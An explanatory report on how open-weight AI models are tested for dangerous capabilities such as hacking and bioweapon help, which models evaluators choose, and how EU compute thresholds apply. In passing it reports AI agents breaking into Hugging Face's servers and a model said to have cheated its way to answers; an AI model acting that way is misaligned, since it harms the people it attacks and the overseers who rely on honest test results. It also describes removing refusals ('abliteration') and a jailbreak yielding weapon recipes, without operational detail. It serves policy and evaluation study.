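# Testing Open-Weight AI Models for Dangerous Capabilities: Which Models Are Tested, Who Can Test Them, and How Selection Affects the Results

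## Open-weight models and tests for dangerous capabilities

Open-weight models are AI models whose developers publish the trained parameters, or weights, so that anyone with suitable hardware can download and run them. Examples include Meta's Llama, DeepSeek's R1, Alibaba's Qwen and OpenAI's gpt-oss. Closed models, such as Anthropic's Claude, have private weights, and users can reach them only through services that the developer controls or licenses. Since 2023, government institutes, non-profit groups and companies have tested both kinds of model for skills that could help someone do serious harm, such as breaking into computer networks or making a biological weapon. They test only some of the available models, and what the public learns about open-weight models depends a good deal on which ones they choose and what they compare them with.

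### What publishing the weights changes

A language model's weights are numbers, often many billions of them, that the developer adjusts during training until the model gives useful answers. The model responds to a user's text by running it through a long series of calculations with those numbers, so anyone who has the file of weights and enough computing power can run the model.

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists seven levels of access to AI models, from models that no outsider can use to releases that include weights, training code and data with no restrictions. It classes the lowest four as closed, including the level at which customers can train a model further through the developer's own service. "Open source" is a stronger claim than "open-weight". Most developers who publish weights withhold the training code and data, and Meta attaches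 restrictive licence terms to Llama.

A hospital can run the file on its own machines and use the model without sending patient records to another company. A research group can fine-tune the model for a minority language or for legal drafting by training it further on a small set of chosen examples. Anyone can also copy the file and pass it on, changed or unchanged.

A developer that releases a model's weights gives up controls it would have if it hosted the model itself. According to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, Anthropic banned accounts after finding that people had used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development". It could do so because Claude runs on a system that the company oversees. A person who runs an open-weight model at home has no account to ban, and the developer sees none of the requests.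 The user can also leave out the filters that screen inputs and outputs. Refusals trained into the weights take slightly more work to remove, by fine-tuning or by "abliteration", a modification that makes a model stop refusing requests. CBS News found more than 8,000 models under the search term "abliterated" on Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing models.

A developer cannot recall an open-weight model after releasing it. In April 2024, Microsoft researchers released a model called WizardLM 2 and deleted it a few hours later because they had missed a required toxicity test. 404 Media reported that by then several people had downloaded it and reposted it on GitHub and Hugging Face. Bengio and colleagues regard removal from the large platforms as a significant barrier for casual misusers, but a determined person can find a copy elsewhere. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model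 Risk Management* (Casper, O’Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with GPT-4o, a closed model. When outside testers found that an April 2025 update of GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI went back to the previous version. OpenAI cannot do the same for its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month.

### The case for open weights and the case against

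A public dispute over these properties began in July 2026, after reports that US officials were considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. On 24 July, Nvidia, Microsoft and others signed an open letter against "premature restrictions", published in full in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Lichtenberg (2026) counted 25 signatories that day, while PPC Land reports 77 and CBS News "more than 70 companies". By 3 August there were more than 270. Google and OpenAI signed within days, although both sell mostly closed models, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). Anthropic did not sign.

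Much of the signatories' case is about competition. They argue that a firm that can download a capable model need not pay top prices for every routine task or depend on a single supplier. They also argue that outsiders can examine an open model and find flaws that might go unnoticed outside the company if the model were closed. There is some evidence that open release helps research. Casper and colleagues point out that the release of DeepSeek R1 let independent researchers do safety work on a model close to the most capable of its day.

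A recent case supports the argument from defence. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers in July 2026, Hugging Face tried to reverse-engineer the attack with advanced closed models, but their guardrails blocked the work as a suspected exploit. AsiaOne's *Nvidia, Microsoft and other tech giants back open-source AI models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face used a Chinese open model instead. The incident shows that restrictions on closed models can hinder defenders, but one case cannot establish that defenders generally gain more than attackers.

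The signatories concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave those risks much more weight in a reply that Anthropic published on 27 July. He denied wanting a ban and called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He worries that people could use capable open-weight models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, because developers have little ability to guard or monitor open weights and cannot withdraw them. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models have already become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

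Both sides have money at stake. The signatories include sellers of chips and cloud services, who gain when customers run their own models, while Anthropic sells access to closed models. The two sides disagree about whether wide access helps defenders more than attackers, and the answer may well differ by field. A company can sometimes patch a software flaw in days. Amodei gives the counterexample of a pandemic virus, which would take years to defend against even in the best case.

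Judging how much danger a single release adds is also difficult. Bengio and colleagues describe estimating its "marginal risk", the increase in danger beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose. But a series of releases can each add only a little risk and together increase it substantially.

Developers may be able to reduce the risk before release by leaving harmful material out of the training data. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which this prevented harmful fine-tuning ten times more effectively than defences added after training, though it may also weaken useful abilities. Casper and colleagues mention studies in which filtering substantially reduced a model's knowledge of biological risks, but also one in which a form of filtering failed on gpt-oss. Filtering is harder for hacking because offensive and defensive knowledge overlap so much.

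Both camps call for testing. The signatories want "rigorous benchmarking and evaluation", with protections tied to demonstrated harms, while Amodei wants mandatory tests before release for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. The timing matters for open-weight models because nobody can recall the copies if a harm is demonstrated after release.

### A cyber task from prompt to score

A dangerous-capability assessment tests whether a model can do, or help a person do, things that could cause severe harm. Evaluators keep the details of their riskiest tasks secret, but an invented "capture the flag" exercise, a common format, is enough to show how these assessments work.

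The evaluator sets up a small web shop on an isolated computer, leaves a known flaw in its login page, and hides a random string of characters, the flag, in the shop's database. In the prompt, the evaluator gives the model the shop's address, tells it that it may use a command line, and asks for the flag. A language model can only produce text, so the evaluator connects it to a program, called a scaffold, that runs each command the model writes and returns the result. The model might look over the site, notice the login page, try several inputs, and get the database to reveal its contents. It then submits a string. A script records one point if the string matches the flag exactly and zero otherwise. The model also scores zero if it uses up its token budget, the limit on how much text it may read and write in one attempt.

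Models can behave differently from run to run, so a single attempt proves little. In the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models up to October 2025, models normally got ten attempts at each task, and their score was the percentage that succeeded. Evaluators average these scores over tasks of similar difficulty. The institute grades difficulty by the experience a human would need, from less than a year for "apprentice" tasks to ten years or more for "expert" ones. By October 2025, models completed about half of the apprentice tasks on average, up from just over 10% in early 2024. More elaborate tests replace the single machine with a cyber range, a simulated network on which the model attempts an attack in several steps.

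A score of 60% measures the model's capability when it attempts the task, not whether safeguards would stop a user from getting that help or whether anyone would be harmed. Harm depends on the attacker's skill and resources, the target's defences, and what the attacker could have done without the model.

Published results often mix up capability and safeguards. Scale AI, a company that builds evaluations, tested about 30 models on DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions with both peaceful and harmful uses. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, the models answered about 50% correctly and the best about 67%, which is a finding about capability. They also answered most of the questions they had flagged as potentially dual-use, which is a finding about safeguards. The security company Mindgard got Moonshot's open-weight Kimi 2.6 to produce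 recipes for sarin and instructions for bombs. That shows a failure of safeguards, but CBS News doesn't mention any check on whether the instructions would work.

Harm is the hardest of these to measure, and evaluators mostly study it by measuring "uplift", which is how much more a person can do with a model's help than without it. The UK AI Security Institute found that non-experts with access to leading models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). Someone with a feasible protocol would still have to carry it out in a laboratory, and the institute cautions that its evaluations leave out some factors that determine real-world impact.

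Safeguard test results matter less for open-weight models than for closed ones because users can remove the safeguards. Testers therefore mainly need to establish what the model is capable of. Refusals can hide this. If the released version refuses to attack a web shop in a test, it scores zero, but a modified copy might score higher.

### Who runs the tests

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is a government research organisation that has studied more than 30 leading systems since 2023. It publishes trends and selected results but has no regulatory power to demand a model or block its release. Its American counterpart is part of NIST, the US standards agency, and has changed its name twice. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, and NIST (2025) recorded the plan to turn it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). By October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing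 Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The new wording matches President Trump's order telling agencies to write "Super Intelligence" for "Artificial Intelligence", as TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’* explains.

CAISI publishes assessments of individual models, including the Chinese open-weight models DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2. Its mandate, as described in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, covers both American and "adversary" systems, and it works with developers through voluntary agreements.

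The non-profit METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) publishes estimates of the length of tasks a model can complete with a given chance of success, measured by how long the tasks take humans. The research organisation Epoch AI publishes an index of general ability, which combined 39 benchmarks in the version Bengio and colleagues used. General ability can rise without an equal rise in any particular dangerous skill. Neither group has legal authority over developers.

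Private evaluators publish some of their findings, and their access to a model is limited to what a contract or public download provides. Scale AI developed DualChem with the American centre under a joint research agreement and kept the questions private so that developers could not train models on them.

Developers test their own models and usually report the results at release. OpenAI, for example, fine-tuned gpt-oss adversarially and reported that the altered versions stayed below its thresholds for high capability. Unlike the outside bodies described here, a developer can delay or cancel the release, but it is also judging its own product.

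### How a partial sample misleads

Suppose five open-weight models come out in October, and an evaluator can run its cyber test on only two of them. It picks A and B, the top two in a general ranking of ability. That rule is its inclusion threshold, the condition a model must meet to enter the test or to appear in a published result or trend. The table gives the scores that all five would get, but readers see only those for A and B.

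| Open-weight model | General ranking | Cyber score | Tested? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 42% | Yes |
| B | 2 | 38% | Yes |
| C | 3 | 61% | No |
| D | 4 | 25% | No |
| E | 5 | 15% | No |

Coverage is the share of relevant models, versions and risks for which someone has published test results. Here, coverage for cyberattack alone is two of five models, or 40%. If biology, chemistry and loss of control also matter and nobody has tested for them, coverage is two of twenty combinations of model and risk, or 10%.

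The evaluator also needs a comparator, a model to measure the others against. The lag is the time between the release of a closed model and the release of the later open-weight model that matches it. Suppose one developer released closed models in January, May and September, and they score 40%, 60% and 75% on the same test. Model A, the better of the two tested models, matches the January model, so the published lag is nine months. If Model C had been tested, it would have matched the May model, and the lag would have been five months.

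The impression changes again when the models are compared with the September model, which A trails by 33 percentage points and C by only 14. The two tested models average 40%, while all five average about 36%. A reader of the published results would therefore think the typical open-weight model is somewhat better at hacking than it is, and that the best one is considerably worse than it is.

A model like C is quite possible, for instance if its developer trained it mostly on code. Bengio and colleagues describe current abilities as "jagged" because systems do well on some difficult tasks and fail on easier ones, so a general ranking does not reliably predict any one skill. Real estimates of the lag range from four months to about a year and depend on choices of this kind. All five models are available for download, so an attacker can use C even if an evaluator did not test it.

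## How evaluators choose which open-weight models to test

Anyone can download an open-weight model, so an evaluator rarely needs the developer's permission to test one. Staff time is a tighter limit. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR first has to find a hosting company that runs an open model correctly and keeps no copy of the private test tasks. Its staff then choose a scaffold by trying the model on a small practice set, launch about 1,000 runs, and check the suspicious ones by hand for cheating. This typically takes at least one or two weeks.

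Computing is cheap by comparison. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that one attempt at a simulated attack on a corporate network cost $46 for GLM-5.2, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. The institute ran ten attempts per model, for totals of about $460 and $12. These figures use advertised prices, so its actual costs may have differed, but token prices are unlikely to explain why it published results for only two open-weight models.

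Evaluators therefore test only some models, and each chooses them in its own way. Some laws use numerical thresholds to determine what developers must do, but UK AISI, CAISI and METR have published no minimum score that would oblige them to test a model.

### UK AISI picks likely leaders at hacking

UK AISI chose GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro for their "candidacy to lead open weight cyber capability" when they came out, and it planned to test Moonshot's Kimi K3 on the same basis. This criterion covers only cyber risk, and it requires staff to judge which model is likely to be the best at hacking before they test it.

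UK AISI doesn't explain how it chooses candidate models. Staff may rely on developers' benchmark tables, public rankings, or quick unpublished tests. Unpublished tests are quite possible, because the institute measured open-weight models released between January and September 2025 internally and later published only the overall range of lags, without naming the models. An outsider can't tell whether the institute passed over a particular model or tested it and kept the result private.

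The forecast for 2026 was about half right. GLM-5.2 was the most cyber-capable open-weight model at the time of testing. V4-Pro did well on short, single-skill tasks, but in the simulated network it did not get as far as Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older closed model that was not among the leaders at hacking. Choosing a model that proves weaker than forecast does little damage because the test reveals the mistake, but the published results would not reveal that the institute had passed over a strong model.

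### CAISI follows the leading Chinese developers

CAISI gives no selection rule in its evaluations of individual models, but its lead findings suggest that it chooses leading Chinese models. It found that Kimi K2 Thinking was the most capable model from a Chinese developer when Moonshot released it in November 2025, and that DeepSeek V4 Pro was the most capable Chinese model that it had evaluated by April 2026. In its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI found that GLM-5.2 was "probably" the most capable open-weight model from any country at its release. CAISI also evaluated several DeepSeek models in a September 2025 report, which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick described in NIST's announcement as an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI".

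Only frontier models count towards CAISI's trend lines. CAISI defines a frontier model as one that is more capable than every earlier model from developers in the same country. The bar is therefore much higher for American open-weight models, which have to beat the closed flagships of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, than for Chinese ones, which have to beat earlier Chinese models, many of them also open.

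OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. Epoch AI gives it 140.8 points on its index of general ability, against 147.3 for o3, a closed model that OpenAI had released in April. If CAISI's measurements are similar to Epoch's, gpt-oss-120b was already too weak to enter the American line when it came out. European models belong to neither line, however capable they are. CAISI plots some non-frontier models as open circles, but they don't affect the trend.

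The choice of models is partly political. MeriTalk reports that the Trump administration's AI Action Plan gave CAISI the job of evaluating frontier AI for national security risks, and a US agency with that job has an obvious reason to start with a rival country's best models. CAISI may also have tested American open-weight models under its voluntary agreements with developers without publishing the results, so the lack of a report doesn't prove that a model wasn't tested.

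An article in Just Security argues instead for common standards for every model, "large or small, open-weight or closed, American or foreign". Its author thinks that, on present evidence, no Chinese model would come close to meeting them. That may be right, but there is much less published evidence on American and European open-weight models, so it is hard to say how many of those would pass.

### Epoch AI ranks, and METR samples

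Epoch AI follows whichever open-weight models score highest on its Capabilities Index, so it doesn't need to make forecasts. Outsiders can check its selection because it is based on a formula applied to benchmark results.

However, the formula can't reliably rank models with similar scores. Epoch gives Kimi K2 Thinking 145.6 points and the July 2025 version of Alibaba's Qwen3-235B 145.8. The uncertainty interval around each score is about ten points wide, and the two overlap almost completely. CAISI considered Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable model in China, but the Qwen model, which is more than three months older, scored at least as well on Epoch's index. A slightly different mix of benchmarks could reverse the order, and an evaluator who can test only one model would then pick the other.

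A model also needs a score before it can lead. Google's Gemma 4 31B, an American open-weight model, is in Epoch's data without one.

METR warns readers not to treat its results as "a complete record of the most capable models". It tends to prioritize evaluations that help assess risks from AI acting autonomously, but it sometimes tests a model to answer a research question or out of curiosity.

METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluation reports published up to September 2026. METR produced 12 of them in partnership with developers, all on closed models. The other three, produced without company involvement, cover DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1, and a group of DeepSeek and Qwen models. The most recent of these three dates from June 2025. For *DeepSeek-R1 Evaluation Results* (2025), METR staff tested the model on a third party's servers and found it only marginally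 better than V3.

METR's chart of time horizons, the lengths of tasks that models can complete, covers a few more open-weight models. METR added gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, one day after its release, and Kimi K2 Thinking that November. Between February and May 2026 it added eight models, all closed. The three recent models that METR lists as still lacking an estimate, Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5, are also closed.

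METR may also have dropped its older results for open-weight models. When METR (2026) moved to a larger set of tasks in January, it produced new estimates for only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. It left some out because they had been far from the frontier at release and were unlikely to change the trend. louismegatron, a forum user who worked with the data in April 2026, found no Chinese model in the new version. METR doesn't need the other models to measure how fast the best ones improve, but leaving them out makes the data less helpful to someone who wants to know what a downloadable model can do.

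### The evaluator has to choose before measuring

Choosing likely leaders to test involves circular reasoning. Z.ai said that GLM-5.2 was the strongest open-source model on standard coding benchmarks, but CAISI notes that Z.ai published no results on cyber benchmarks. In June 2026, an evaluator looking for the open-weight model best at hacking had to infer hacking ability from coding and general ability, or run its own tests first. If it chose models by general ability and GLM-5.2 then scored highest, GLM-5.2 had beaten only other models that also looked strong in general. CAISI writes that GLM-5.2 "probably" had the highest cyber capabilities of any open-weight model, while UK AISI makes the same claim without the "probably".

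How much this matters depends on how well general ability predicts hacking. There is some evidence that it predicts fairly well. To combine results from many benchmarks, CAISI uses a method from educational testing called item response theory. It gives each model *i* a single capability number, θᵢ, and each task *j* a difficulty number, δⱼ. The probability that the model completes the task is

pᵢⱼ = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ),

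where σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. A model whose capability equals the task's difficulty succeeds half the time. CAISI chose this version partly because it predicts results well. If the formula were exactly right, the model with the highest θ would have the best chance on every task, and an evaluator could safely test the top of the ranking and ignore the rest.

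But a formula that gives each model one number can't show that a model is stronger in one area than in others. CAISI also fits a separate scale for cyber tasks. GLM-5.2 was similar to an OpenAI model from December 2025 on the overall scale, but to an Anthropic model from February 2026 on the cyber scale.

A clearer example is CAISI's evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, which compared the model with several older ones, including gpt-oss, on two cyber benchmarks and six others covering software engineering, science and general knowledge, and mathematics. Kimi beat gpt-oss on all six non-cyber benchmarks, usually by a wide margin. On the cyber benchmarks, the two models had similar averages, 45.3% for Kimi and 45.9% for gpt-oss. Kimi solved 50.5% of the tasks in CVE-Bench against 42.2% for gpt-oss, but gpt-oss led on Cybench by 49.5% to 40.0%.

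Two benchmarks are limited evidence, and CAISI published no error margins for these scores. Still, an evaluator who tested only the model with greater general ability would have missed that gpt-oss, an older American model, was just as good at hacking. The comparison exists only because CAISI used gpt-oss as a baseline.

Developers' claims are a weak substitute for a ranking. V4 Pro looked roughly level with the leading American models on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, but it did worse on several unreported benchmarks that CAISI had committed to in advance. When evaluators are choosing what to test, an exaggerated claim at worst wastes their time. Missing results are more of a problem, because evaluators have less reason to look at a model whose developer publishes no cyber results.

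By contrast, Axios reported on 14 August 2026 that Z.ai had warned that GLM-5.3 was very good at finding and exploiting security flaws (*A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026). The company delayed the release of the weights for two weeks to strengthen its controls. At least four organisations published assessments over the next eleven weeks. CAISI published its assessment on 17 September and Anthropic on 29 September (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, 2026). The security firm Irregular followed in October (Pogorelec, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, 2026), and Japan's AI Safety Institute on 30 October (日本時事新聞, *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価*, 2026).

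The timing doesn't prove that the warning prompted the tests. GLM-5.2 had done well enough that evaluators would probably have tested its successor anyway. But if warnings do attract testers, a developer that says nothing faces less scrutiny than one that is open about the danger.

Claims about which model leads also depend on which models were tested, and readers often aren't told. The Straits Times reports in *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* that GLM-5.3 gave the strongest performance Irregular had recorded from an openly available model, but it doesn't list the other open models Irregular had tried.

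Evaluators could reduce this circularity by running a short cyber test on a dozen or more open-weight models and saving the expensive tests for those that do best. Scale AI ran its chemistry questions on about 30 models, so broad screening is feasible, at least for tests of that kind. UK AISI may already do something similar in private. A short test would at least measure cyber skill, though it would still miss a model that does well only with a large token budget.

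### Downloads as a second criterion

An evaluator could instead test the models that most people use. CAISI has collected some evidence on how widely models are used. Its September 2025 report on DeepSeek compared Chinese and American models on adoption as well as on performance, cost and security. CAISI also compared Hugging Face downloads one month after each model's release, and found that Kimi K2 Thinking had only 10% as many as DeepSeek R1 and less than 5% as many as gpt-oss.

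CAISI presents these download counts as a finding about Kimi, and nothing in the evaluation suggests that they influenced the choice of model. They do show that general capability and adoption can favor different models. Kimi K2 Thinking was the obvious model to test based on general capability, but people had downloaded gpt-oss more than 20 times as often, so it should have come well before Kimi if adoption were the criterion.

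Download counts are a rough measure of use. A cloud company can download a model once and serve it to thousands of customers, while an automated system may download the same file every day. People also rename and repost models. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that Chinese open-weight models were already widely used across the American economy, but that much of this use was "hard to track". Monthly counts are also unavailable until the month ends.

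Whether adoption is a good criterion depends on the risk. If a model is easy to trick into leaking its user's data, the harm grows with the number of users, so the most popular models deserve the most attention. But a capable attacker needs only one copy of a model to misuse it deliberately, so Kimi K2 Thinking's low adoption count is weak evidence of how dangerous it could be if someone misused it.

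### Small, specialised and modified models

Choosing models by rank tends to exclude small ones, since larger models from the same developer usually score higher. UK AISI and CAISI both tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* reports that the Israeli security company A Security tested V4.1 Flash, from DeepSeek's cheaper line, in November 2026. A Security built web applications with planted flaws and ran its own four-agent system with each of seven models. V4.1 Flash found 93% of the flaws in every run, ahead of GLM-5.3 and five closed models. It cost $0.81 per confirmed flaw, compared with $9.54 for the cheapest closed model.

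A Security sells cybersecurity services, its test covers one kind of hacking, and the results depend partly on how well each model fits the company's system. V4.1 Flash is also newer than V4 Pro, so the test doesn't show that DeepSeek's small models are better hackers than its large ones. But someone who follows only flagship models would not have expected this result, and a cheap model that finds flaws reliably appeals to attackers as well as defenders.

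A specialised model, such as one trained mostly on exploit code, is even easier to miss. UK AISI's rule suits such a model better than Epoch's because UK AISI is looking specifically for hacking ability, but its staff would still have to hear about the model.

Evaluators can also choose to test later versions of models they have already tested. GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2. Z.ai's description of the model on Hugging Face, *GLM-5.3*, attributes every improvement to post-training, the training that follows the long initial stage. Z.ai reports that GLM-5.3 more than doubled its predecessor's scores on benchmarks for exploiting flaws, and that cyber ability developed faster than the company had expected. The assessments of GLM-5.2 were therefore a poor guide to what its base model could do only about two months later.

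In principle, anyone with the weights of GLM-5.2 could have tried to improve the model as Z.ai did, although few people have the company's data, staff and computers. Evaluators noticed GLM-5.3 because a well-known company announced it under a new version number. If an unknown group had uploaded an equally improved copy under another name, none of these selection rules would reliably have identified it.

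The same goes for copies with their refusals removed. CAISI tested none in its GLM-5.2 assessment. Hugging Face hosts thousands of these copies, too many for anyone to test them all, but evaluators might use download counts to find the few that people actually use and start with those.

### Published assessments since mid-2025

The table lists some of the main open-weight releases since mid-2025 and the evaluators that have published dangerous-capability results for them. "None found" means that general searches on 4 December 2026 turned up no such results. The searches did not cover every model by name, so the last column in particular is probably incomplete.

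| Model | Developer | UK AISI | CAISI | METR | Others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss | OpenAI (US) | None found | Comparator only | Time horizon | OpenAI |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | DeepSeek (China) | None found | Assessment | None found | None found |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Moonshot AI (China) | None found | Assessment | Time horizon | None found |
| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot AI (China) | None found | None found | None found | None found |
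| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek (China) | Assessment | Assessment | None found | None found |
| GLM-5.2 | Z.ai (China) | Assessment | Assessment | None found | None found |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI (China) | Joint assessment with CAISI | Joint assessment with UK AISI | None found | None found |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai (China) | None found | Assessment | None found | Anthropic, Irregular, Japan's AI Safety Institute, A Security |
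| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | Xiaomi (China) | None found | None found | None found | None found |
| Muse Glimmer | Meta (US) | None found | None found | None found | None found |
| Mistral Large 4 | Mistral AI (France) | None found | None found | None found | None found |

The amount of testing behind each entry in the table can vary widely. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* appeared on 23 July 2026, before Moonshot had published the weights, and the two institutes ran only some of their cyber tests because of how the model was hosted. The table may also be missing results for some models. UK AISI's unnamed models of 2025 could include gpt-oss or DeepSeek V3.1, and FedScoop doesn't name the models that Scale AI tested on chemistry.

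All six models that CAISI assessed are Chinese, which fits its apparent rule, but origin doesn't explain everything, since MiMo-V2.6-Pro is also Chinese and has no entry. The apparent omission of Kimi K2.5 is harder to explain. Epoch AI gives Kimi K2.5 148.2 points, more than Kimi K2 Thinking or Z.ai's GLM-5, which came out two weeks after K2.5. Kimi K2.5's rank and origin seem to fit CAISI's pattern, yet CAISI's next assessment after Kimi K2 Thinking appears to have been of DeepSeek V4 Pro, about five months later.

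At least five organisations tested GLM-5.3. The repetition has some value, because each organisation used its own tasks and a single test can go wrong. But the public probably learned less from the fifth assessment of GLM-5.3 than it would have from a first assessment of Muse Glimmer or Mistral Large 4.

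## Which models the law and company policies require to be tested

UK AISI and CAISI decide for themselves whether to test a model such as Muse Glimmer or Mistral Large 4. Where the law requires a test, the developer is responsible for it. Lawmakers have mostly based this requirement on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model. In their own safety policies, developers instead describe dangerous abilities they promise to look for. Developers can often comply with the law or their own policies without publishing full results, so a model may have undergone tests that outsiders don't know about.

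### The EU threshold and the open-source exemption

The EU's AI Act reserves its strictest duties for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". Developers must evaluate these models, including through adversarial testing (deliberately trying to bring out harmful behaviour), and must reduce the risks they find. Under the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, a model is presumed to belong in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single calculations, such as multiplications). The Commission can also designate a model that used less compute if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

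Developers must notify the Commission within two weeks when a model meets the threshold or they expect it to, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) explains that developers can dispute the classification by showing that the model's capabilities don't present a systemic risk.

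The Act's exemption for open-source models doesn't excuse any of them from testing for dangerous capabilities. A developer qualifies by publishing the weights under a licence that lets anyone use, change and redistribute the model. The developer then doesn't have to prepare the technical documentation that the Act otherwise requires for regulators and for companies that build on the model, but must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The exemption doesn't apply above the systemic-risk threshold, where developers of open models have the same testing duties as developers of closed ones. Below the threshold, the Act doesn't require developers to test any model for systemic risks, whether open or closed.

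The Act covers foreign developers that offer a model in the EU, and making a model publicly downloadable counts as offering it. These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, evaluate a model itself, and fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of models that were on the EU market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Collecting a fine from a company with no European business would be difficult, and an order to withdraw a model would not remove copies people had already downloaded.

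Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice or by other adequate means, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. A company that doesn't sign the Code still has to test. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) mentions reports that Mistral had committed to the Code. Meta refused to sign, and the first list of signatories, in August 2025, included no Chinese developer.

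A developer can skip the independent outside evaluation that the Code normally calls for if its new model is "similarly safe or safer" than one whose risks it has already assessed and accepted. To qualify, the new model must score no higher than the old one on short benchmarks relevant to the risk. The developer must also know of no difference in design, abilities or safeguards that would make the new model more dangerous.

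This avoids needless testing of minor variants, but short benchmarks can miss abilities that need a large token budget. A closed model would also be a questionable reference for an open-weight one, because the developer may have accepted the closed model's risks only with filters and monitoring in place, and a downloaded copy lacks them.

Most changes that users make to open-weight models create no new duty to test. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* describes the Commission's rough criterion, under which someone who modifies a model legally becomes its provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Removing a model's refusals ("abliteration") uses a tiny fraction of that, so the people who made the thousands of abliterated copies on Hugging Face almost certainly don't count as providers.

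Specialised models may also be exempt from the EU's testing requirements. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* cites the governance expert Luiza Jarovsky, who says that models trained only for narrow tasks are not covered by the rules for general-purpose models, even if they used enough compute to meet the threshold. The developer of a model trained only to write exploits might therefore have no duty to test it, depending on how narrow the Commission judged the model to be.

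### Estimating the compute behind DeepSeek V4 Pro

Outsiders can estimate a model's training compute if the developer publishes two numbers. One is the number of active parameters, meaning the weights that the model uses for each token (a word or piece of a word). The other is the number of tokens in the training data. The usual approximation is

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens.

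The 6 is the approximate number of operations that training requires per active parameter for each token. The model uses about two to make its prediction, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the parameter takes about four more. According to PPC Land, the Commission's guidelines give 7.5 × 10²² operations for a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens. Multiplying those two numbers by 6 gives the same result.

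DeepSeek's V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, but only 49 billion are active for any one token. DeepSeek says that it trained the model on more than 32 trillion tokens, so the estimate is

6 × (49 × 10⁹) × (32 × 10¹²) ≈ 9.4 × 10²⁴ operations.

That is about 6% below the EU threshold and less than a tenth of the 10²⁶ operations that American state laws use. The estimate is too close to the EU threshold to show whether V4 Pro exceeds it. With 34 trillion training tokens, the estimate would reach 10²⁵. The formula also leaves out post-training and the generation of synthetic training data, both of which count towards the EU total. V4 Pro may well exceed the threshold, but only DeepSeek has the records to check.

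The largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1, released in July 2024, exceeds the threshold. It has 405 billion parameters, all of them active, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, nearly four times the threshold. V4 Pro came out almost two years later and is far more capable, but on this estimate its training used only about a quarter as much compute.

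### Why compute is a weak proxy for danger

Better training methods explain part of that difference, and they mean that a fixed threshold covers fewer dangerous models over time. Developers can widen the gap further through distillation, which means training a smaller "student" model to reproduce the behaviour of a larger "teacher". Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) explains that the student doesn't have to go through the teacher's training. Training a 30-billion-parameter student on a trillion tokens of a teacher's output would take about 1.8 × 10²³ operations, less than 2% of the EU threshold. The student wouldn't match its teacher at everything, but it might come close on the skills its developer chose to copy.

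Compute used at run time doesn't count. A model can often solve harder problems if it writes a long chain of reasoning before answering, or makes many attempts and checks which one worked. Writing a million tokens takes V4 Pro roughly 10¹⁷ operations, a hundred-millionth of the EU threshold. An attacker who raises the token budget from one million to 100 million might get much further into a network, but this doesn't change the model's legal status.

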